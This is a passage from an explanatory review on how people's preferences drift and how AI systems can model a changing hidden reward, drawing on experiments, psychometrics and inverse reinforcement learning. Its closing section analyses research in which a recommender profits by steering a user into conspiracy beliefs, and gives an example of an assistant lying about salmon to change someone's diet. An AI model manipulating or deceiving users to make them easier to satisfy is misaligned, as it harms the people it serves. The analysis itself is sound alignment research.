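Researchers can separate chance, passing states and lasting change by varying the time between repeats. Suppose a person always has a 90% chance of choosing A over B. Two of their answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whether the questions are ten minutes or ten years apart. A passing state often lasts for a whole session, so it makes answers differ more between days than within a day, but no more between years than between weeks. Lasting change makes answers differ more as the gap grows. If 10% of answers differ within a session, 18% between days or weeks, and 30% after five years, then very roughly 10 points come from chance, 8 from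 passing states and 12 from lasting change. But people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it, which makes preferences look more stable over short gaps than they are.

Answers can drift even within a single session. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people each made 210 choices between snacks, with 60 pairs coming up twice. The more choices people made between the two appearances of a pair, the less often they picked the same snack both times. If each snack had a fixed value and the randomness in people's choices stayed constant, the gap would make no difference. Memory could explain some of the decline, but Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people's state of mind also shifts as they choose. Seeing French fries, for example, might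 make someone want something salty for the next several choices.

### Judgments about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how moral judgments change over several days. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and made 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

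Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only this group. They may have been more careful than the people who dropped out, and therefore more consistent.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly divided. Keswani and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is more than random noise, because it was greater when people found a comparison difficult, took many features into account or thought for longer. But the Boltzmann rule also predicts more errors when two options are close in reward. Under that rule, people would depart from their usual answer 6% of the time if β times the difference in reward were 2.75, and 20% of the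 time if it were 1.39, so a fixed θ could produce the whole range. The measure combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so it does not show whether answers differed more after two days than after ten minutes.

A second measure gives better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often a person's models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, beyond what chance would produce. A model fitted to 60 answers will be inaccurate, which lowers the agreement between any two sessions, but random errors would not make agreement fall as the gap between sessions grows. Agreement did fall as the gap grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). At least some people therefore seem to have changed how they decided within a week or so.

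To find out who changed and how, the researchers divided participants at the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models fitted to each session | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down in a similar way |
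| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing how much each one counted |

Keswani and colleagues also trained a neural network on each person's answers, using the Boltzmann rule, and tested it on held-out answers. On average, the networks made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some of this gap would exist even if nobody's θ had changed, since no model can predict random departures. However, when they trained the networks on a single session, the networks' predictions for the least stable group got worse as more comparisons went by. This happened for three of the four sessions they tried and is harder to explain by constant noise.

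They offer two explanations for why people in the first two groups came to rely on fewer features. These people may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case an AI system should probably ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, as people seemed to do in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments with noises, in which case their later answers are the better guide. People in the other two groups may not have formed a view yet, or they may have thought that such a serious decision called for weighing everything afresh each time.

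Choices alone could not show which explanation is right, because someone who is tired and someone who has concluded that years of life matter most will both pick the patient with more years to gain. The timing of the change might help, since tiredness should build up during a session and wear off before the next one, while a conclusion should last. But people can also become bored with a study as a whole, and that boredom could last between sessions too.

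Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, and they asked those who completed all five sessions. People with stable answers rated more features as important than their choices suggested, which might mean they were taking shortcuts. Two other comparisons of what people reported with what they chose showed no significant difference between people with stable answers and the others.

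### Risk and patience over the years

Much longer studies exist for people's willingness to take risks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people in 33 long-running surveys. The researchers calculated test–retest correlations, which show whether the people who take more risks than others at one time still do so later. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Researchers often repeat a test after one or two weeks, and *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as a benchmark for a reliable measure.

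Bagaïni and colleagues then used a model that separates random error from gradual change. In this model, reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not due to random error.

| Type of measure | Example | Average reliability | Lowest and highest by area of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | How willing someone is to take risks in general | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
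| Reported behaviour | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Tasks | Percentage of risky choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

Smoking is among the most stable measures in this literature. But addiction can keep people smoking when they would rather stop, and people without cars have few chances to drive dangerously. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that reported behaviour reflects such factors as well as an appetite for risk.

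The tasks were the least reliable measures, which is a problem for methods that infer θ from choices. In a typical task, three quarters of the differences between people were error. It is hard to tell a slip from a passing mood when surveys are months or years apart, so this error probably includes both. It is not evidence of lasting change. The model estimated gradual change separately and found a similar pattern for all three types of measure, with some change but also long-term stability. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age.

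If the problem is mostly error, more data should help. A standard formula in psychology gives the reliability of an average of n repetitions as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. For r = 0.25 and ten repetitions, this is 2.5 / 3.25, or about 0.77. The formula assumes that the repetitions measure the same thing and that their errors are independent, so ten repetitions in one afternoon would not remove the effect of that afternoon's mood. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a general risk factor extracted from 39 measures. When 109 people repeated the measures after six months, the factor had a reliability of 0.85. This is good evidence for a hidden quantity that stays fairly constant for at least half a year.

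It is less clear what such a quantity could predict. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures of risk preference, and of about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Unreliable measures do not seem to be the main reason these correlations are low, since reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in them. So although a user's description of their attitude to risk reflects something stable about them, an assistant could not safely use it to infer which lottery or pension they would choose.

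Test–retest correlations also don't measure changes that people share. If everyone became more cautious at the same rate as they aged, everyone would keep the same rank and the correlation would stay at 1. That matters little to a researcher comparing people, but an assistant that relied on one user's original preferences for thirty years would end up taking risks the user no longer wanted.

People can also change their minds about waiting while their attitude to delay stays the same. Kanwal and Tran note that people often plan to wait for a larger reward when both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it is about to become available. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of this behaviour, an amount A received after a delay D is worth A / (1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. Suppose someone's k is 0.1 per day and they can have $50 in 30 days or $60 in 35 days. The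 two payments are worth $12.50 and $13.33 to them now, so they plan to wait for the $60. Thirty days later, the $50 is available at once and the $60 is worth only $40, so they take the $50, even though k hasn't changed. An assistant can explain both choices with a fixed θ if its reward function includes this kind of discounting. If it doesn't, the assistant will conclude that the person's preferences have changed.

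### Basic values and wishes about the end of life

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. In the research they cite, values such as security, achievement and benevolence are relatively persistent, and people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. For example, the user with the unpredictable lunches could have valued health throughout.

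Values are not completely fixed either. Kanwal and Tran cite large surveys in which values differ between generations, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's explanation that early living conditions shape core values. They also report that adolescents care more about novelty and social approval, while older people give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability. A designer who models only the most abstract layer will have a more stable θ, but it will be little help with specific choices such as what to order for lunch.

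Doctors rely on preferences staying stable when they follow an advance directive, a document in which a patient records wishes about future care. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people rated the importance of six aims of care over 24 weeks. The importance of being comfortable was stable for 86% of them, and that of four other aims, such as staying independent, was stable for at least 80%. The importance of extending life was stable for only 61%. Much of this change was not visible in the group figures, where 43% considered extending life important at the start, 32% after 12 weeks and 39% after 24.

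*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that newer studies, which ask people more often and over longer periods, find that goals and preferences change. Earlier reviews suggested that preferences were stable, but they relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. The 2025 review links this instability to projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their current preferences will persist when their health or emotions change. A healthy person may therefore be sincere and confident about what they would want when seriously ill, and still be wrong. The evidence is fairly narrow, however, since *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found that researchers had mainly studied white older adults living at home in North America or Europe.

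### Whether choosing changes what people want

Asking people to choose might itself change their preferences. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm to test this. People rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists traditionally explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having accepted the chosen item's faults and given up the other's advantages. In this account, people reduce the discomfort by changing their opinion of both items.

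In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that ratings of chosen and rejected items can move apart after a choice even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone rates two posters at 5 out of 10, but half the people really value the first at 6 and the second at 4, and the other half value them the other way round. Each person chooses the poster they like better. When they rate the posters again, with new errors that average out to zero, the chosen posters will average 6 and the rejected ones 4. This two-point gap appears because each person chose the poster they had first rated too low and rejected the one they had rated too high.

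Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, yet their prints had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, which the later choice could not have caused. Without this second group, the experiment would have seemed to show clearly that choosing changes preferences.

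The remaining difference of 0.45 places was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect, because the students varied enough to make the margin of error about 1.3 places either way. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem was incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered. The art print results do not depend on the theorem.

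*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 later studies that had corrected the design in various ways, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication explained it. In Chen and Risen's experiment, an effect of that size would have been about 1.2 places, which is within the margin of error. On balance, the evidence therefore favours a real effect, though a smaller one than the original experiments suggested. Kanwal and Tran add that the effect occurs most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. People comparing two similar answers from a language model often have such preferences.

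Choosing does not always change preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with lotteries that paid real money. One lottery offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first chose lotteries like this over plainly worse ones, such as one with a 27% chance of the same prize. Others rejected them for plainly better ones. Everyone then chose between each original lottery and a new one that involved a real trade-off, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. Across eight such pairs, participants picked the original lotteries 6.05 times on average if they had chosen them in the first stage and 6.02 times if they had rejected them.

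The study had 586 participants and an analysis fixed in advance, so it is strong evidence that merely picking a lottery does not make people want it more. It does not contradict Enisman and colleagues. Dissonance should arise when people have to give something up, and the choices in this study's first stage were easy and left nothing to regret.

Researchers also disagree about how long the change lasts. In Simon and colleagues' experiments with imaginary job offers, most of the shift in ratings disappeared within minutes or days. By contrast, PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations three years after choosing them. This happened only if they had made the choice themselves, not if a computer had told them what to choose. That comparison does not by itself remove the problem Chen and Risen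 identified, because a person's own choice, unlike a computer's instruction, reveals something about their tastes.

The snack experiment offers another way to separate a change in preference from an inaccurate first rating. Before choosing, participants stated how much they would pay for each snack, up to $3. Zylberberg and colleagues raised a snack's value by a fixed amount each time a person chose it and lowered it by the same amount each time they rejected it. The best-fitting adjustment averaged $0.18. The adjusted values predicted people's choices and response times better than the stated prices did.

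The method worked better when Zylberberg and colleagues went through the choices in their true order than in reverse. The order should not matter if this were Chen and Risen's artefact again, with the choices merely correcting inaccurate prices. The true order also worked better in a second dataset, but not in a third, in which people alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

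Even so, choosing a snack may not be what changes its value. Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which a person's thoughts about each snack shift gradually, so a choice reveals a state of mind that is likely to influence the next choice too. Whether choices cause the changes or only reveal them, a recent choice predicts the next one better than an old choice does. An assistant that assumes a fixed θ, like the one that ordered lunches, cannot make use of this.

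## Models in which the hidden reward changes

An assistant that assumes a fixed θ can watch a user eat ten healthy lunches followed by ten tasty ones and never consider that the user has changed. The obvious repair is to let θ move, which requires two rules:

- The transition rule, P(θ at t+1 | θ at t), gives the probability that θ moves from one value to another between questions.
- The observation model, P(answer at t | θ at t, context at t), gives the probability of each answer, given the current θ and circumstances such as the wording or the menu.

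A θ that follows such a transition rule is a dynamic latent state. The fixed hidden reward model is the special case in which θ never changes.

### Filtering

To estimate the current θ, the assistant alternates between two steps, a procedure known as filtering. Before each answer, it applies the transition rule to its belief, because θ may have moved since the last one. After the answer, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule as before. If b(θ) is the belief after the last answer, the new belief is

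b′(θ′) ∝ P(answer | θ′, context) × Σ P(θ′ | θ) b(θ),

where the sum runs over all values of θ, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose the user is in a "health" state or a "taste" state, has a 5% chance of switching each week, and gives one answer a week that fits the current state 80% of the time. The assistant starts with an even prior and sees twenty answers for health, then three for taste. If the assistant treats θ as fixed, the seventeen extra answers for health give odds of about 17 billion to one that θ is health.

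After the first twenty answers, the switching model gives health a probability of 0.983. This could never go much higher, because the user might have switched in the past week. To allow for a possible switch before the next answer, the model lowers the probability to 0.95 × 0.983 + 0.05 × 0.017 = 0.935. The first answer for taste lowers it to 0.187 / (0.187 + 0.052), or 0.78. The second lowers it to 0.43 and the third to 0.16, so under this model the user now probably prefers tasty food.

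The assistant also uses later answers to revise its estimates of the user's past states, which statisticians call smoothing. After the first answer for taste, the assistant put the probability that the user was still in the health state at 0.78. After all three answers, it lowered the probability for that same week to 0.31. The revised estimate comes too late to change that week's lunch, but it can help a designer decide which old feedback to trust.

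The switching model reacts quickly, but it raises false alarms. Even if the user always prefers healthy food, there is about a 28% chance that they will answer for taste three times in a row at some point in a year. The assistant would then order the wrong lunches for a while, though two answers for health would bring its belief that the user prefers healthy food back to about 0.80.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed switching rate. At 1% per week, the final probability of health would be 0.49 instead of 0.16. At 50%, only the latest answer would affect the result. A designer could try to learn the rate from data, but someone who changes their mind once every few years provides few examples.

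### Inferring rewards that vary over time

Much of the research on changing rewards studies animals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes an earlier method, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that an animal's goals shift gradually with fatigue, satiation and curiosity. That method represents the reward as a mixture of a few maps of how attractive each place is, with proportions that change smoothly. The 2023 paper instead models the animal as switching between separate intentions, much as the lunch user switches between health and taste. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers a reward that varies over time, but tests this step only in simplified settings with a limited number of positions and actions, because the calculation is impractical in continuous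 settings.

Changing rewards are harder to infer than fixed ones because many more of them fit the same behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with a changing reward, the identification problem arises at every step. They build on a result that lets a designer assign any value to being in each place at each moment, and then find a changing reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. On a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, the behaviour leaves 1,250 of these values undetermined. If the designer sets them all to zero, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, which amounts to assuming that the person wants only to act as they do.

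Shehab and colleagues therefore add an assumption about how rewards change. In one version, the reward is constant except for rare switches. An agent might explore, become thirsty and head for water, then go home. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this efficiently finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches.

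The algorithm was tested on simulated agents whose reward switched five times in 50 steps. With 200,000 recorded runs, it found 1.1 switches on average. With a million it found 3.5, and with eight million it found all five at the right times. When data were scarce it missed real switches, but it never found more than five.

Eight million runs would be hard to collect from people, but a bigger obstacle is that the method relies on every run following the same schedule of rewards. This let the algorithm count how often agents chose each action in a given square at a given step. A person goes through their own changes only once. A designer could pool data from many people, but would then have to assume that they all change in the same way at the same time, or find some other way to line up their changes.

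In another version, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward is always a mixture of a few unknown features. They recovered features for "home" and "water", then used the learned rewards to predict behaviour in two grids with new obstacles, where their method came closest to the true behaviour both times. But allowing a reward to change does not guarantee better predictions. The earlier method with smoothly varying rewards did better than a fixed reward in one grid and worse in the other, although they could only give it far fewer demonstrations and they told the fixed-reward method the true features.

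### Linking one period's estimate to the next

Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, studies decision-makers who repeatedly divide scarce resources, as hospitals and power networks do. Here θ is the set of weights they give to competing priorities. One way to estimate a changing θ is to choose the whole path of values that minimises

(misfit to each period's decision) + λ × (total movement of θ between periods).

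If λ is zero, θ is estimated separately for each period. If λ is very large, the estimate stops changing and θ is in effect fixed. Cha also gives a method for data that arrive one decision at a time. It makes a limited adjustment to the estimate after each decision.

Cha compared this kind of linked estimate with two alternatives, a fixed θ and separate estimates for each period. Cha used simulated data with drift, noise and a sudden shock, so the true θ was known throughout.

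| Simulated task | Estimate of θ | Average error in θ | Cumulative decision loss | Movement of the estimate relative to true movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several shared resources | Linked across periods | 1.32 | 1,215 | 0.96 |
| | Separate for each period | 1.30 | 1,917 | 57.91 |
| | Fixed | 1.78 | 2,480 | 0 |
| Power network | Linked across periods | 2.51 | 2,503 | 0.64 |
| | Separate for each period | 3.08 | 2,998 | 94.86 |
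| | Fixed | 3.17 | 3,447 | 0 |

In the first task, the separate estimates were as accurate on average as the linked ones, but they moved 58 times as much as the true θ. They would therefore make the decision-maker seem to change their mind constantly, when nearly all of the movement was noise. A fixed θ had the highest decision loss in both tasks, so even poor tracking of the changes led to better decisions here than ignoring them.

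Even the linked method had difficulty recovering from large shocks. After the largest shock, it took about 146 periods to recover in the first task and had not recovered after 200 periods in the second. If each period were a week, 146 periods would be almost three years.

Cha also proves that when θ moves, the one-at-a-time method's total extra misfit over T periods grows no faster than √T × (1 + V), where V is the total distance that θ moves. The average extra misfit per period therefore shrinks towards zero if V grows more slowly than √T. If a person's preferences drift at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average will shrink towards zero.

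### Discounting old feedback

A simpler approach is to give old answers less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies this to direct preference optimisation, a way of training a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper uses the Boltzmann rule with a reward that may change over time, gradually or suddenly. Each comparison's weight shrinks exponentially with its age, by a factor γ per time step. When γ = 1, all comparisons have equal weight, and the method reduces to ordinary direct preference optimisation with a fixed reward.

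Discounting doesn't require a list of possible states or a switching rate, but the designer has to choose γ. In the lunch example, with γ = 0.95 per week, the twenty answers for health still outweigh the three for taste by odds of about 80,000 to one. With γ = 0.7, the probability of health falls to 0.19, close to the switching model's 0.16. But all past answers together count for no more than about 3.3 new ones at that setting, even if the user has answered consistently for years.

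This kind of forgetting also reduces the weight of all feedback at the same rate, even though people's views on the right length for an answer may shift within months and their dislike of being insulted does not. If preferences follow the seasons, last December's feedback may be a better guide to this December than feedback from this October. And if the developer has hired new judges since collecting the older data, the average judgment can change without anyone's preferences changing.

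### People who are still learning what they like

A person's choices can also change because they are learning what they like. In that case, θ may be fixed while the person's estimate of it changes, as in Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. A user who watches comedies for a month and then settles on thrillers may have preferred thrillers all along.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) presents an early formal model of this situation. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In this version, the human does not know the rewards at first but experiences the result of each choice. A robot helps, but it observes only the human's choices, not their results. The model drops the cooperative game's assumption that the human knows θ from the start.

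Chan and colleagues found that people who do better alone do not necessarily do better with a robot's help, because the robot depends on what it can learn from their choices. Someone who returns to a café after every good visit and goes elsewhere after every bad one shows the robot how each visit went. Someone who averages over many visits before changing cafés may choose better alone, but the robot learns less from each choice.

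*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies when an observer can work out a person's true reward just by watching them. The answer depends on how the person learns. The paper covers both simple repeated choices and tasks in which each action changes the situation.

They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option tends to zero. An observer can then learn the best option by predicting that it is whatever the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total shortfall over a period is 10, the observer's total shortfall is at most 11. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function. Someone who always watches thrillers could have no regret whether they like every genre equally or dislike everything else. This is a worst-case result,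 and a person who tries other genres may reveal more. But if the person watches only thrillers, the observer has no basis for a recommendation when none are available.

The other learner follows the Boltzmann rule, using an estimate of the reward that approaches the true one over time. Because this person sometimes chooses inferior options, and chooses the worst ones least often, an observer can infer the whole reward function from how often they choose each option. Suppose someone watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, the observer takes the logarithms of these shares and subtracts their average to estimate rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if every option keeps a reasonable share of the choices. They conjecture, but do not prove,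 similar guarantees for two other measures of error, including how well the observer identifies the best option.

The proof assumes that the observer knows β and that the person's errors follow the Boltzmann rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a poor model of people's limited reasoning, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need an exact estimate of every option's value. The proof also makes the even stronger assumption that the person's estimate approaches a true reward, so it does not cover people whose final preference depends on the experience they happened to have, as it seemed to in the repeated auctions.

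### Telling drift from noise and context

Each of these models adds hidden values without adding answers. With a year of weekly answers, a fixed-θ model estimates one θ from 52 observations, while a model with a new θ each week has to estimate 52 values from the same data. If each week also has its own context effect, there are 104 values to estimate. The problem of the bets and their bias terms then recurs every week, because any change in the answers could be due to θ, the context or chance.

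The timing of the answers helps separate drift from noise. If θ never changed and three of 23 answers went against it by chance, those three could fall anywhere in the sequence. The probability of their being the last three is 1 in 1,771. So the pattern in the lunch example is good evidence that something changed around week 21. But the restaurant might have changed its menu that week, or the app might have started showing photographs of the food. Either change would produce the same pattern even if the user's θ stayed the same.

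Separating these explanations takes further assumptions or a different way of collecting the data:

| Assumption or design | What it helps to separate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| θ moves only a little at a time | Gradual drift from noise | A sudden change, such as after a diagnosis, looks like noise at first |
| The designer repeats some questions in the same context | Drift from the effects of new options or wording | People may remember and repeat their earlier answers |
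| The designer knows when a shock occurred | A lasting change from gradual drift and chance | The event may also have changed the options or the person's circumstances |
| Learning slows down with experience | Learning from drift that continues | Someone who takes up a new interest starts learning again |

Smoothness does not help if the choices contain too little information. Cha tested this with noiseless data. When the decisions contained enough information to determine θ, the method recovered it almost exactly. When Cha removed some of that information, large errors remained. Similarly, if the healthy lunch on a menu were always the cheapest, an assistant could watch a user for years and not learn whether they cared about health or price.

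A designer can also reduce the number of things to infer. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) warn that a full model of hidden states and rewards may not be identifiable from the data, and that even if it is, estimating it may take a very large dataset. They therefore assume only that each person belongs to one of a few types, and that people of the same type rank the options in the same order. Two patients of the same type can then prefer the same treatments even if one rates all pain as more severe. In simulations, their method did about as well as one that was given the full reward distributions, and better when people used different rating scales. Mwai and colleagues keep each person's type fixed, but others have built related models in which the hidden state changes.

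A designer can test whether any fixed θ could explain a person's purchases, without assuming a particular reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat for this kind of test, and applies it mainly to inferring the goals of radar systems. Suppose salads cost $10 and burgers $5, and someone buys four salads and one burger for $45. The next month the prices are swapped, and they buy one salad and four burgers, again for $45. Each month, they could have bought the other month's basket for $30. If more food is always better, no fixed utility function can explain both purchases. The test shows that the fixed model fails, but not whether the person changed, made a mistake or was buying for guests.

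### Fixed tastes and changing circumstances

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. For example, they discuss how people who listen to a lot of good music want to hear more of it, which looks like a change in taste. In Stigler and Becker's account, the listeners' desire for musical appreciation stays the same, but practice helps them get more of it from an hour of listening.

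Both kinds of model can describe the same history. Suppose someone values an evening of television at 2 and an evening of music at 1, but after a year of concerts values the music at 3. In a model with a changing θ, the weight on music has risen from 1 to 3. In Stigler and Becker's version, the weight on appreciation is always 1, while the listener's skill, which is part of their circumstances, has risen from 1 to 3. Both models predict that this person will switch from television to music. If the transition rule for θ depends on past listening in the same way as skill does, the models also make the same predictions about every other choice.

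Stigler and Becker accepted that their thesis could not be proved directly. They defended it as a better way to do research, because a researcher who can't attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste has to keep looking for a cause. This is sound advice when the cause can be measured, as hours of listening can. But if researchers may invent an unobserved skill for every change in behaviour, fixed tastes can explain anything, just as a θ that takes a new value for every question can.

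An observer who leaves out part of a person's history can mistake a fixed reward for a changing one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) studies rewards that depend on past events as well as the present situation. A person who wants coffee only until they have had a cup follows one fixed rule, but an observer who doesn't know whether they have had it will think their preferences keep changing. The paper's method infers the fixed rule by including the history in the data.

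In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead define θ as a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. A listener's trained ear would count as part of this θ because it changes how they evaluate a concert.

The choice between a fixed and a changing reward matters when someone has to judge whether a change was good. In Stigler and Becker's version, the listener's standard stays the same, and the year of concerts made their evenings better by that standard. If θ changes, the year may have been worthwhile by the person's later preference for music but not by their earlier preference for television. A designer can always turn a changing reward into a fixed one by treating θ as part of the state of the world, but Carroll and colleagues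 point out that this does not settle which of the person's reward functions to use when judging the change.

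## When an AI system's own actions change the preferences it serves

Kanwal and Tran describe a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over one weekend. A model in which θ drifts can represent that change without explaining its cause. If the recommender's choices are part of the cause, a system that aims to satisfy the listener can succeed either by playing what the listener already wants or by playing whatever will make the listener easier to please.

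### A model in which the AI can change θ

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions, an AI system acts at each step, its action affects the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The Dynamic Reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues lets the person change too. It has five components:

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
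- Θ is the set of values that the person's θ can take.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′, given the current state, the current θ and the AI's action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, that score the step from s to s′.

The next θ depends on the AI's action, so the AI can influence the person. Each reward function can score any step, including steps where the person has a different θ. For instance, someone trying to quit smoking has a view today about the cigarette they will crave next week. The same history can therefore have several totals, so the designer has to choose a trajectory objective U(ξ), which gives each history a single score.

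One natural choice is real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's θ at that step and adds up the scores. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to this, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. Bob's two reward functions are:

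| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original θ | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's θ as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the AI adds up real-time reward over H steps, its horizon. If it always leaves him alone, the total is 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the reward is −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2). Over two steps, leaving him alone gives the higher total, 20 compared with 0. Over three steps, influencing him gives 100 compared with 30, and over ten, 800 compared with 100. This result doesn't require the AI to misunderstand Bob, since it correctly predicts that he will be satisfied.

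Those ten steps of conspiracy theories would score −1,000 under Bob's original θ and +1,000 under his later θ. Ten steps of being left alone would score +100 under the original θ and −1,000 under the later one. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every θ the person might have.

Adding the two Bobs' scores makes sense only if a point means the same to both of them, and nothing in their feedback establishes that. A defender of real-time reward could argue that the original Bob's −100 is too small. If he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, he should report a bigger loss for ten steps of it than for three. Carroll and colleagues answer that the later Bob could then raise his own figures until the total favored him again, and neither would have a reason to stop.

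### What counts as influence

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know how they would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with one in which the AI does nothing at every step:

- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of θ that results when the AI does nothing.
- A policy influences the reward if it leads to a different distribution.
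- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the reward.

A system can meet the last definition without having anything like an intention. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers past a bakery because that road is the quickest, and some of them start to like pastries. If every best route passes the bakery, the app has an influence incentive, even though its objective doesn't include pastries. Other researchers reserve the term for systems that gain from changing the preference itself. Carroll and colleagues use the broader definition because side effects can also do harm.

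These definitions don't imply that influence is bad, since a good teacher also changes what students want. They also depend on a clear definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a feed that has to show something. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

Bob's story also mixes changed beliefs with changed preferences. Suppose an assistant falsely tells someone that salmon is full of mercury, and they switch to chicken. If they return to salmon as soon as they learn the truth, the assistant changed only a belief. But if they have come to prefer chicken after months of eating it, they will keep eating it even after learning the truth, because the assistant's lie also led to a change in their preferences.

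Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They include beliefs in θ anyway because existing methods learn from feedback, which reflects both beliefs and preferences. A designer who could separate the two would still have to decide how to use them. One option is to score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that the AI could not gain by deceiving them.

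### Why neither long nor short horizons remove the incentive

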